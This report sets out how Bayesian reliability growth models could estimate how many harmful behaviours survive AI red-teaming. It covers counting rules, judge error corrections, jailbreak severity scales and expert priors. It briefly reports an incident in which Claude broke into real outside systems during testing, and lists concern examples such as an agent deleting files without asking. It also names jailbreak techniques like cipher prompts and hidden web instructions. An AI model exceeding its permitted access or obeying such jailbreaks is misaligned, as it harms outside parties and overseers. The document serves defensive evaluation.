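# Estimating how many harmful behaviours survive AI safety testing with Bayesian software reliability growth models

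## What reliability growth models do and why AI testing might borrow them

A software reliability growth model estimates how many faults remain in a program from the failures found in testing. Engineers have used these models since the early 1970s to help decide when to stop testing and release. The program's reliability grows as testers find faults and programmers remove them. The US Department of Defense calls this cycle "test, analyze, and fix", according to a National Academies chapter on growth models. Bayesian versions combine the test record with what experts believed before testing began.

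AI developers face a similar decision. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day), a company has people and programs try to make it do harmful things. Suppose they find four ways to do this and the company fixes all four. Whoever approves the release then needs an estimate of how many others remain. The count of four doesn't provide one, because four could be nearly all of them or a small sample of a hundred.

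### The basic terms

Karanta's *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation* (2006) follows the engineering standard that distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure is an occasion on which the program does not do what it should. The fault lies dormant between failures. Harmful behaviour in an AI model can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code, so "fault" must cover any distinct underlying weakness, while a failure is one observed harmful output or action. For example, a chat model might refuse to write malware when asked in English but comply when the request is in a simple cipher. If twenty testers each get malware from it that way, they have recorded twenty failures caused by one fault.

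Exposure, written t, is the amount of testing done, measured in hours, attempts or messages. Four failures in ten hours is a very different result from four in a thousand hours, but the two look the same in a report that leaves out exposure.

A prior is the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the test data come in, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose a security lead thinks there is a one-in-two chance that a new model has the cipher weakness, and a four-in-five chance that the planned tests would reveal it if so. The tests would certainly find nothing if the weakness were absent, and would have a one-in-five chance of finding nothing if it were present. If they find nothing, the probability that the weakness exists therefore falls from one half to one sixth. A Bayesian growth model applies the same reasoning to the unknown number of faults.

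The Poisson is the usual distribution for counts. It gives the probability of seeing 0, 1, 2 or more events when events happen independently at a steady average rate, and its only parameter is the mean. With mean λ, the probability of exactly n events is exp(−λ) λ^n / n!. If testers find two new faults a week on average, they have a 14% chance of finding none in a given week, a 27% chance of finding exactly two and about a 5% chance of finding five or more. The models below use the same distribution to describe uncertainty about how many faults a system contains.

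### Three founding models

Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, and that each fault has the same chance μ of causing a failure per unit of exposure. They also assumed that testers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that the repair works and breaks nothing else. The failure rate therefore starts at Nμ and falls by μ with each repair. A program with ten faults, each with a 1% chance per hour of causing a failure, fails about once every ten hours at first and about once every twenty hours after five repairs. After t units of exposure, testers will on average have found N(1 − exp(−μt)) faults, a number that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

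In Littlewood and Verrall's (1973) model, each interval between failures has its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The distribution shifts as repairs accumulate, and Pai (2002) explains in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that the pace depends on the quality of the programmers and the difficulty of the task. A repair will probably lower the rate, but the model allows that it might not. This is more realistic than assuming that every repair lowers the rate by the same amount. As Littlewood and Sofer point out in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, an engineer cannot be sure whether even a successful repair removed "a large fault or a small one". However, Littlewood and Verrall's model does not include a total number of faults, so it cannot estimate how many remain.

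Goel and Okumoto (1979) treated the discovery of faults as a Poisson process whose rate declines as testing goes on. The number found by time t is then a Poisson count, and its mean follows the same flattening curve as in Jelinski and Moranda's model. According to Pai, the models differ in the meaning of N, which is a fixed number for Jelinski and Moranda and an expected number for Goel and Okumoto. With an expected number, two programs written to the same standard could contain different numbers of faults, such as eight and fifteen. Quigley and Walls, in *Confidence Intervals for Reliability Growth Models with Small Sample Sizes*, note that a Bayesian can reconcile the two approaches by putting a Poisson prior with mean λ on Jelinski and Moranda's N. The expected number found by time t then becomes λ(1 − exp(−μt)). This combination is the natural candidate for AI testing because it can include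 expert judgement and it produces a count.

### Why engineers turned to priors

The early models relied on maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. This method estimates N, the total number of faults, poorly when there are few failures. Suppose two test teams each see three failures in 55 hours, the first after successive waits of 20, 15 and 20 hours and the second after waits of 10, 15 and 30. Under Jelinski and Moranda's model, the maximum-likelihood estimate is an infinite number of faults for the first team and exactly three for the second, which would mean the second team's program has none left. The second team's data hardly justify such confidence, because an infinite number of faults fits them nearly three-quarters as well as three does.

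Both results occur with real software. According to Littlewood and Sofer, the estimate is infinite whenever a straight line fitted to the successive waiting times does not slope upward. In one of the data sets that John Musa of Bell Labs collected, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. In another, the estimated number of remaining faults was repeatedly zero from the 25th failure onward, even though the program kept failing.

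Their explanation is geometrical. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the failure rate plotted against the number of repairs is a straight line sloping downward. The line starts at the initial failure rate, which the early data determine fairly well. It reaches zero at N, far to the right, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate of N a lot. The estimate becomes trustworthy only when testers have found almost all the faults, and they can't tell from the data when that has happened.

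Littlewood and Sofer's remedy was to put priors on the initial failure rate and on the size of each step. They deliberately used uninformative priors, noting that prior knowledge is not easy to turn into numbers, so their better predictions did not come from expertise. Quigley and Walls did use expert knowledge. Their engineers could list their worries about a design, which supported a prior for the number of faults, N, but could not say how quickly tests would turn those worries into failures. Quigley and Walls therefore took the prior for N from the engineers and estimated μ from the data. Their example is a complex electronic system in which testing revealed no faults in the first 500 hours, three in the next 500 and one in the 500 after that. Four events are very little data for estimating both N and μ, and the engineers' prior for N left only μ to estimate from the data.

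Pai adds that Bayesian models have the further advantages of producing an estimate before any failure has occurred and using failure-free running as evidence. Their weak point is the prior. Karanta warns that experience with other software is "of very limited use at best", because small differences in code can produce large differences in behaviour. If that also holds for successive AI models, an expert's experience with one model may be a poor basis for the prior on the next.

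### How AI developers test, and the software counterparts

Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a standard way of scoring the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports unsafe responses to 11.08% of baseline prompts across the systems tested, and to 18.65% when the prompts carried jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. Developers also use red-teamers, people or AI systems that deliberately search for harmful behaviour. The automated search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 21 of them rated high-severity. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for attacks that work. Developers then make fixes, such as more training, changed usage policies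 and tighter filters, but they may have little time to do so. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described red-teaming as often "the last pass", done when development is typically complete and any finding may mean expensive rework.

Each of these has a rough equivalent in ordinary software testing.

| AI testing | Software counterpart | What a growth model could use |
|---|---|---|
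| Benchmark | Fixed test suite | Failures per attempt, though repeat runs reveal few new faults |
| Red-teaming | Exploratory and penetration testing | The exposure at which each new fault first appeared |
| Bug bounty | Bug reports from outside users | Extra faults, usually with no record of the effort spent |
| Retraining, policy changes, tighter filters | Patches | The point at which a known fault stops counting as remaining |

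Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) draw much the same parallel in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treating retraining and policy revision as repairs and measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. The parallel is looser in red-teaming than the table suggests, because a growth model needs a record of the hours without failures as well as the failures themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes most red-teaming as ad hoc, with testers trying creative prompts, recording the failures and writing a report.

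### What has been tried on AI so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a reliability growth model fitted to a frontier model's safety test results, though several pieces of work come close.

Pan and colleagues fit a simple growth model to data from self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode, as failures and used mileage as the measure of exposure. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, with no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox. They think the same methods would work for AI agents that use software tools, but the necessary logs, which would record each failure with the amount of use and the system version, do not yet exist. In their view, the field is held back more by poor measurement than by a lack of statistical methods.

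Researchers have also applied growth models, on a small scale, to failures caused by deliberate attacks. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes models fitted to the failure counts of an image classifier under adversarial attack. In this case a failure is a wrong label on a doctored picture, which is much easier to define and count than a harmful answer from a chatbot.

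*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives Goel and Okumoto's curve for language-model agents as the limiting case in which failures are rare. It studies whether an agent completes its task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is closer in method. It uses a set of informative priors to avoid relying on a single one, and weights the results by the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system meets in real use. It then calculates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing, but does not estimate how many separate weaknesses cause the failures.

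Risk can be estimated without counting faults. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates directly from a small evaluation to the risk at deployment scale. A count is still useful for a release decision because it helps developers judge whether another month of testing would find much. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the modelling of advanced AI risks as "still in its infancy" and call for structured expert judgement that analysts update with evaluations and red-team results. A Bayesian growth model is one way to combine expert judgement with those results.

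### The assumptions behind the count

The estimate of surviving harmful behaviours is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Five assumptions matter most for AI. The least plausible seem to be that tests are independent and that fixes are perfect.

1. Faults are separable, so that testers can tell whether two failures come from the same weakness. The 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B might be 47 faults or a dozen faults found several times over, and the estimate of what remains depends on which.

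2. The detection rate is known, or the data are good enough to estimate it. The simplest models also require it to be the same for every fault. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) gives a reason for doubt: the area of risk named in red-teamers' instructions affected the harms they elicited about as much as the choice of target model did. A weakness in an area that no instruction mentions may have a detection rate close to zero, and more hours of the same testing will not help.

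3. Tests are independent. Red-teamers who find something that works usually try variations on it, and the automated search on GPT-OSS-20B bred new prompts from earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume independence, and they restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

4. Fixes are immediate and perfect, and they introduce no new faults. Karanta observes that the total number of faults usually has a meaning only on this condition. A programmer can often patch one function and leave the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour on requests that have nothing to do with the fault. Pan and colleagues accordingly want the affected parts retested after every change, since the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

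5. Test conditions resemble use. An hour of expert attack is unlike an hour of ordinary conversation, and it may reveal faults that users would hardly ever reach while missing some that they would meet every day. To get from a number of faults to a rate of harm, an analyst has to know how often real use triggers each one, and a red-team log does not contain that information.

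## Defining a failure, a fault and an hour of testing

A growth model uses the faults that testers have found and the exposure, or amount of testing, at which each one first appeared. Software teams can usually record both, but a team testing an AI model first has to decide what counts as a fault and how to measure exposure. Those decisions can change the estimate from no remaining faults to an infinite number.

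### What counts as one fault

Programmers can usually agree on how many faults they have fixed, because each fault is a piece of code and each repair is an edit to it. Faults in a trained model are harder to count, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights acting together. If a model writes malware when asked in cipher, a tester could define the fault as that exact prompt, all prompts in cipher, the harm category (malware), or a learned tendency such as treating disguised text as harmless.

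The choice of what counts as one fault can limit the total before testing starts. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 distinct harmful intents in ten categories and four families of jailbreak technique. Testers could find at most ten faults if they counted by category, four if they counted by technique family, and up to 7,826 if they counted by intent.

In an invented log, testers obtained 40 harmful outputs, each from a different prompt, in 2,000 attempts. The prompts fall into ten families when grouped by wording trick, and these produced 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 outputs. Grouping them by subject instead gives three harm categories, each with several outputs.

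*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses a simple estimate of what testers have not yet seen, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of faults seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. For this log, it gives the chance that the next harmful output will come from a new fault. If many faults have appeared only once, new ones are probably still arriving. The estimate is too high on average, because some of those faults are common ones that happened to appear once.

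A second estimate assumes that all N faults are equally easy to trigger. Each fault would then produce 40/N outputs on average, and testers would expect to see N(1 − exp(−40/N)) of the faults. Setting that equal to the number of faults they saw and solving for N gives the estimate.

| What counts as a fault | Faults found | Seen exactly once | Chance that the next harmful output is a new fault | Faults remaining, if all are equally easy to trigger |
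|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Family of prompts | 10 | 4 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Individual prompt | 40 | 40 | 100% | infinite |

So the same 40 outputs could mean that testing is finished or that it has barely begun. The families in the middle row are also too uneven for the equal-rate model to fit. With only 0.2 of 10.2 faults remaining, the next harmful output would have a 2% chance of being new, whereas the other method gives 10%.

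The family of prompts is the most workable unit to count as a fault. Individual prompts are too fine, since a request can always be rephrased, and harm categories are too coarse, because closing one route to malware leaves the others open. A learned tendency is closest to what an engineer means by a fault, but testers can't identify it from a log of outputs. Developers also often make repairs at the level of the prompt family. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teamers who used "visual synonyms" to get sexual images past the defences of the image generator DALL-E. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Anthropic made a similar repair in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS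 for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company trained a new classifier, an AI system that screens conversations, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

Two failures can be counted as the same fault if the fix intended for one should also stop the other. Retesting after the fix shows whether the grouping was right. The number of faults therefore depends on which fix the developer chooses. Ten families of failures would count as one fault if a broad round of retraining should stop them all, but as ten if each needs its own narrow filter.

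Combinations of techniques are harder to group. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across a class of harmful requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports "tens to hundreds" of them in two of four frontier models, all built by combining simple public techniques. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a tester could log 165 faults by counting combinations but only ten by counting techniques. Counting techniques is probably more accurate if blocking one disables every combination that contains it. The experts who supply the prior have to use the same counting rule as the testers.

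### Why severity needs separate counts

Suppose a model has 20 faults. Testers have a 6% chance per hour of finding each of the 18 minor ones and a 1% chance per hour of finding each of the two severe ones. After 50 hours they will on average have found 17.9 of the 20, but 1.2 of the 2.1 that remain will be severe. A single pooled count would hide this, and a pooled detection rate would come almost entirely from the minor faults. Counting minor and severe faults separately avoids the problem, but the severe group may contain only one or two findings, so its estimate will depend heavily on the prior.

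Testers need a scale to sort faults by severity, and until recently AI developers had no common one. The Fable 5 jailbreak showed why a common scale matters. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the US Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals from using the model, which led Anthropic to withdraw it from the public altogether. Yet Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the same things without being jailbroken into anything unusual.

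In July 2026, when Anthropic brought the model back, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
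| Breadth of capability gain | Works on one narrow target | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

The sum gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is available in the near term, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

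This last provision means that the same finding can be a failure under one threshold but not under another. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores CJS-0. A team that counts everything at CJS-1 or above would record a failure in 2021 but not today, whereas a team that counts any failure to refuse a harmful request would record one in both years. Much current measurement is based on refusal, including the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December.

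This complicates a growth model because a fault can drop out of the count without being repaired, when other tools catch up, and can rise a level when somebody publishes the technique. Testers should therefore use the same comparison date for the whole campaign.

Discoverability also overlaps with the detection rate. If a jailbreak counts as more severe partly because it is easy to find, the severe group will contain more of the easily found faults, and testing will seem to remove severe faults faster than it does. It would be better to group faults by what an attacker gains, which the first two axes measure, and use the detection rate to account for how hard they are to find.

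The draft covers only cyberattacks, and it may change. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Resilient Cyber also objects that the draft's four axes leave out what the model controls, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot.

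### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A person or an automated judge has to decide whether each output meets the definition of a failure. Large campaigns use automated judges, often without stating what the judge should look for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

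They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as real successes for the attacker. The judges' labels differed from the researcher's and from one another's, as also happened with the judge models in Franco's campaign. This was partly because the judges used different definitions of harm. Some counted any response without a refusal phrase, even an obvious joke, while others looked for content that could hurt someone. The guideline for human labelling varied with the request. A response about weapons or hacking counted if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm.

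The cutoff also changed the number of failures. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. With the same ratings, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, or about 48 failures, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%, or about 14.

Once testers have settled on a definition, they can correct for a judge's errors if they know two rates. The miss rate, m, is the share of real failures that the judge passes as harmless, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If T attempts contain R real failures, the judge will flag on average

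K = R(1 − m) + (T − R)f,

so the estimated number of real failures is

R = (K − fT) / (1 − m − f).

Llama Guard 3, one of the eight judges, missed 3 of the 48 real successes and flagged 20 of the other 992 responses, giving a miss rate of about 6% and a false-positive rate of about 2%. If it flags 200 outputs in a new campaign of 5,000 attempts, the estimate is (200 − 100) / 0.92, or about 109 real failures. Nearly half of the flags are false, and the judge has missed about seven failures. The HarmBench classifier, another of the eight, missed 21 successes and wrongly flagged six responses. At those rates it would flag about 91 of the same 5,000 outputs, and correcting that count would again give about 109 failures.

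The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Twenty false alarms in 992 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 1.3% to 3.1%, which would put the number of real failures between about 146 and 50, respectively. Error rates measured on one model also may not apply to another. The HarmBench classifier missed 5 of the 22 real successes against Llama-2 but 16 of the 26 against Llama-3. Even these 48 successes are one person's judgement, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

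Error rates also vary with severity. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations and compared the results with a stronger classifier's. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Testers who keep separate counts by severity should therefore use a separate miss rate for each level.

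The formula corrects the number of failures, but a growth model needs the number of faults. A false alarm will often look like a new fault that has appeared only once. If the four single-output families in the invented log were all false alarms, the estimated chance of a new fault would fall from 10% to zero. A person can remove most false alarms by reading the flagged outputs, which is manageable for 200 outputs.

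Misses are harder to deal with, and they don't occur at random. Of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on Llama-3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation. A fault stays hidden only if the judge misses every failure it causes. That would be unlikely for a common fault if misses were random, but a judge like this could miss a whole family of faults however long testing went on. Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs is of limited help, because with seven missed failures among 4,800 outputs, a sample of 480 would contain fewer than one on average. Sampling by type of request and running a second judge with different weaknesses would be more efficient.

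Testers can also miss failures by not giving the judge the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A fourth came to light later, in transcripts that the company had not realised involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

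### What an hour of testing measures

Testing exposure should be measured in a unit that gives each fault a roughly constant chance of being found. Hours are the easiest unit to record for human testers, but they include time spent thinking, writing up findings and repeating attempts that already failed. When software does the testing, an hour count is of little use without the number of copies running in parallel.

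Attempts are easier to compare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% against the first model and 95% against the second. However, an attempt can be one message or a long conversation. Counting messages removes that ambiguity, but the tenth message of a slow persuasion may work only because of the previous nine, so it is unclear whether to count it as a separate test.

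Computing power is a natural measure of effort for automated attacks, but it excludes human effort, and a larger attacking model uses more of it per attempt. Money can measure both human effort and computing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliably jailbroken. Money is useful for describing an attacker's budget, but it is a poor measure of testing time in a growth model because prices change.

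No unit of testing effort makes an expert's hour equivalent to a tool's, because the ratio between them varies from fault to fault. For example, an expert might find a fault triggered by odd encodings at a rate of 0.02 per hour, and one that takes patient persuasion at 0.05. An automated tool that tries thousands of short prompts an hour might find them at rates of 0.5 and 0.001. After 100 expert hours, the encoding fault has a 14% chance of remaining undetected and the persuasion fault less than 1%. After 100 tool hours, the encoding fault has almost no chance of remaining undetected, but the persuasion fault has a 90% chance. An hour of the tool is therefore equivalent to 25 expert hours for the encoding fault and about one expert minute for the persuasion fault.

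The solution is to record hours separately for each kind of tester. If a fault has detection rate μ₁ for experts and μ₂ for the tool, and the tests are independent, the chance that it remains undetected after t₁ expert hours and t₂ tool hours is exp(−μ₁t₁ − μ₂t₂). This requires estimating more rates, but adding the hours together would assume that the two rates are equal.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that when a machine generates the tests, how often a fault appears reflects the machine's randomness, not how people use the product. Their estimate describes users' risk only if each observation is a real user's encounter with a fault. It also requires a record of repeated encounters with the same fault, so a log that testers have reduced to one entry per fault can't be used.

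Ordinary red-team records are not designed around these definitions of a failure, a fault and an hour of testing. Ahmad and colleagues list their common elements as the prompt and response, the category, the risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. These elements describe findings and leave out the attempts that found nothing. The same is probably true of the outside reports that Anthropic invites on Fable 5 jailbreaks.

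### What to write down before testing

A tester who chooses these definitions after seeing the results can get almost any estimate by regrouping the log entries. A short specification for a chat model could read as follows.

1. System: the exact model version, filters and interface under test. Any change to them starts a new section of the log.
2. Failure: for weapons and hacking, any usable step towards the goal; for misinformation, content that could plausibly deceive. Attach five borderline examples with rulings.
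3. Fault: failures that one planned fix should stop. Two people group the log separately, and the team reports the estimate under both groupings.
4. Severity: separate counts for minor and severe faults, according to what an attacker gains over the tools available on a stated date.
5. Judge: the model, prompt and cutoff, with miss and false-positive rates from a human-labelled sample of this system's outputs. A person reads every flagged output and a sample of the rest from each type of request.
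6. Exposure: hours for experts and attempts for automated tools, on separate clocks. The log includes every attempt, successful or not, and keeps repeats of known faults.

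## Eliciting the experts' prior

Once the counting rules are settled, experts can estimate how many faults a system contains before anyone tests it. A well-documented way of asking them comes from Reliability Enhancement Methodology and Modelling (REMM), an aerospace project that the UK Department of Trade and Industry helped fund. Customers had begun to demand a "reliability case", meaning evidence that a product would meet its reliability requirements (Marshall, Walls and Jones, *Reliability enhancement methodology and modelling*, 2002). Walls and Quigley turned interviews with engineers into a prior for a growth model in *Building prior distributions to support Bayesian reliability growth modelling using expert judgement* (2001). *Elicitation of Structured Engineering Judgement to Inform a Focussed FMEA*, by Walls, Quigley and Balderstone, describes the steps in detail.

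### How the interviews work

A facilitator who understands both the method and the technology lists the areas relevant to the design, such as its functions, parts, manufacture and maintenance. At least one engineer from each area takes part. Some overlap in their expertise helps cover the points where two areas meet. For a frontier model, the areas might include safety training, the filters around the model, tool use, languages other than English and each field of misuse.

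The facilitator interviews each engineer alone for about an hour, since people tend to be more open in private. Engineers with a broad view of the design go first, followed by the specialists. The facilitator and engineer talk about "concerns" instead of faults so that nobody feels accused of bad work.

The facilitator and the expert go through the design piece by piece or, if it is a variant of an existing product, change by change. The facilitator maps each worry on a wall chart, with its causes and consequences, until they agree on a problem that could lead directly to a failure. For a chat model, "the safety training may be weak" would be too vague, but "the model complies with harmful requests written in cipher" would be specific enough.

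The engineer then marks a line to show how likely the concern is to turn out to be a fault in use if nobody changes the design. Without that condition, the engineer would also have to guess how well later tests and repairs will work. Each concern has its own line so that the first answer does not influence the rest.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) lists four common biases. Experts may have a stake in the answer, combine several calculations incoherently, stay too close to an earlier figure, or overestimate the probability of events that are easy to remember. In an AI company, a manager whose product is waiting for approval might give low probabilities of harmful behaviour, and a tester who remembers last year's most famous jailbreak might overestimate the chance of a similar one. A facilitator who suspects bias can either explore it with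 the expert or leave out that expert's answers.

After the interviews, the facilitator removes duplicate concerns. In a specimen record, one concern came up three times, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.5. Adding these would give 1.65 expected faults, although there can be at most one. Their average is 0.55. The experts then meet to check the list and agree on a value or range for each shared concern. The facilitator notes any remaining disagreement so that the analyst can try the calculation both ways.

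There is little evidence of how well this works. Walls and colleagues describe a company that used a shortened version, with group sessions only, on a power system for a military jet. The company thought it had focused its testing better, but could not say how much effort it had saved or whether the product was more reliable.

### From ten concerns to a prior

Suppose interviews about a new chat model produce ten concerns after the facilitator removes duplicates. We ignore severity here to keep the arithmetic short.

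| Concern | Probability that it is a real fault |
|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests in cipher | 0.9 |
| Gives way during long role-play | 0.9 |
| Obeys instructions hidden in web pages | 0.8 |
| Answers a harmful request split over several messages | 0.8 |
| Refuses less often in rarely used languages | 0.8 |
| Follows harmful text inside images | 0.7 |
| Trusts false claims of professional authority | 0.7 |
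| Deletes files without asking when it writes code | 0.6 |
| Loses its safeguards in very long conversations | 0.5 |
| Lets a stored memory unlock forbidden topics | 0.3 |

The probabilities add up to 7, which is the expected number of real faults on the list whether or not the concerns are independent.

The list leaves out whatever no expert thought of. Facilitators reduce the gap by covering every part of the design and asking at the end for anything missing, but Walls and colleagues acknowledge that experts can only describe what they know. The analyst therefore has to add an allowance for unnamed faults. Suppose that 24 faults were eventually found in the company's last two models, and its experts had named 14 of them in advance. If the experts have named the same share this time, the seven faults expected from the list are seven-twelfths of the total. So λ, the prior expected number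 of faults, is 12, including five unnamed faults.

The allowance is the least certain part of the prior and makes up over 40% of it. It is also probably too low, because the 24 faults do not include any still undiscovered in the older models.

A prior also needs a spread. If the ten concerns are independent, a concern with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, so a concern at 0.9 adds 0.09 and one at 0.5 adds 0.25. The total variance is then 1.78, a standard deviation of 1.3 faults. This gives the list a 95% chance of containing between five and nine real faults. A Poisson distribution with the same mean of 7 has a variance of 7 and puts only 66% of its probability on that range. It also gives a 10% chance of more than ten faults, which is impossible for a list of ten concerns.

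The narrow spread depends on the concerns being independent, and they probably are not. Suppose the developer used a new safety training method that is equally likely to work or fail, and the experts would expect 5 real faults on the list if it works and 9 if it fails. The mean is still 7, but the variance roughly triples, to about 5. The narrow spread also depends on the experts' probabilities being right and the list being complete.

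Adding a Poisson allowance with mean 5 to the ten independent concerns gives a variance of 6.78. A Poisson prior with mean 12 for the total N has a variance of 12 and gives a 92% chance of a count between 7 and 18. This wider range is more believable for a new model, and the Poisson form makes the posterior easy to calculate.

### Why experts judge the count and not the detection rate

Engineers know where a design is weak because they made it, but how quickly testing exposes a weakness also depends on the test. In the trial that Quigley and Walls describe, the project manager decided to raise the stress levels to bring out faults that the engineers believed were there, which would have made any earlier guess at the detection rate out of date. Nobody can observe a failure rate directly. Bedford and colleagues describe it as a parameter of a model, and experts find it easier to answer questions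 about events.

If testers have found j faults, at exposures t₁ to tⱼ, in a test of total length t, Quigley and Walls hold the experts' λ fixed and estimate the detection rate as the value of μ that satisfies

μ = j / (t₁ + … + tⱼ + λt exp(−μt)).

The numerator is the number of faults found. The denominator is the total time that faults spent undetected. Each fault found contributes the time until its discovery, and each of the λ exp(−μt) faults expected to remain contributes the full length of the test. Because μ is on both sides of the equation, the analyst starts with a guess for μ, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until the value stops changing.

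Suppose 40 hours of testing on another model reveal two faults, one after 10 hours and one after 30. The estimated rate at which testing finds each fault is about 0.0045 per hour if the experts expect 12 faults (λ = 12) and 0.0099 if they expect 6. Experts who expect fewer faults therefore also raise the estimated rate, even though nobody asked them about it.

Coolen (2023), in *Discussion of Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, recommends asking experts about quantities they could observe and then choosing a prior that fits their answers. Analysts can also check a prior against what the experts expect to observe. For example, if λ is 12 and μ is 0.01 per hour, testers should find about 2.2 faults in the first 20 hours and have an 11% chance of finding none. If 20 hours without a fault would astonish the experts, then λ or μ is too low.

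### Combining several experts

Experts may still disagree about the total number of faults after they have agreed on the list. Suppose one expert has a Poisson prior with mean 6 and another has one with mean 18. Averaging the two means gives a Poisson prior with mean 12 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a low probability to both experts' best estimates. Averaging the probabilities they give to each possible number of faults is better. The result also has a mean of 12, but its standard deviation is 6.9 because it allows for either expert being right.

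The average can also give more weight to better experts. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows, and those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) relies on discussion instead. Experts make private estimates, discuss why they differ, and revise their estimates in private. The analyst then averages the revised estimates without requiring the experts to reach a consensus.

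Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, tried both methods together for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. The experts answered the 17 questions of interest and also test questions about similar subjects. The results below are for 14 test questions in the first round, before any discussion. Widths are given as a share of the full range of the experts' answers.

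| Source of the 90% range | How often it contained the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single expert | 36% | 31% |
| Equal-weight average | 93% | 63% |
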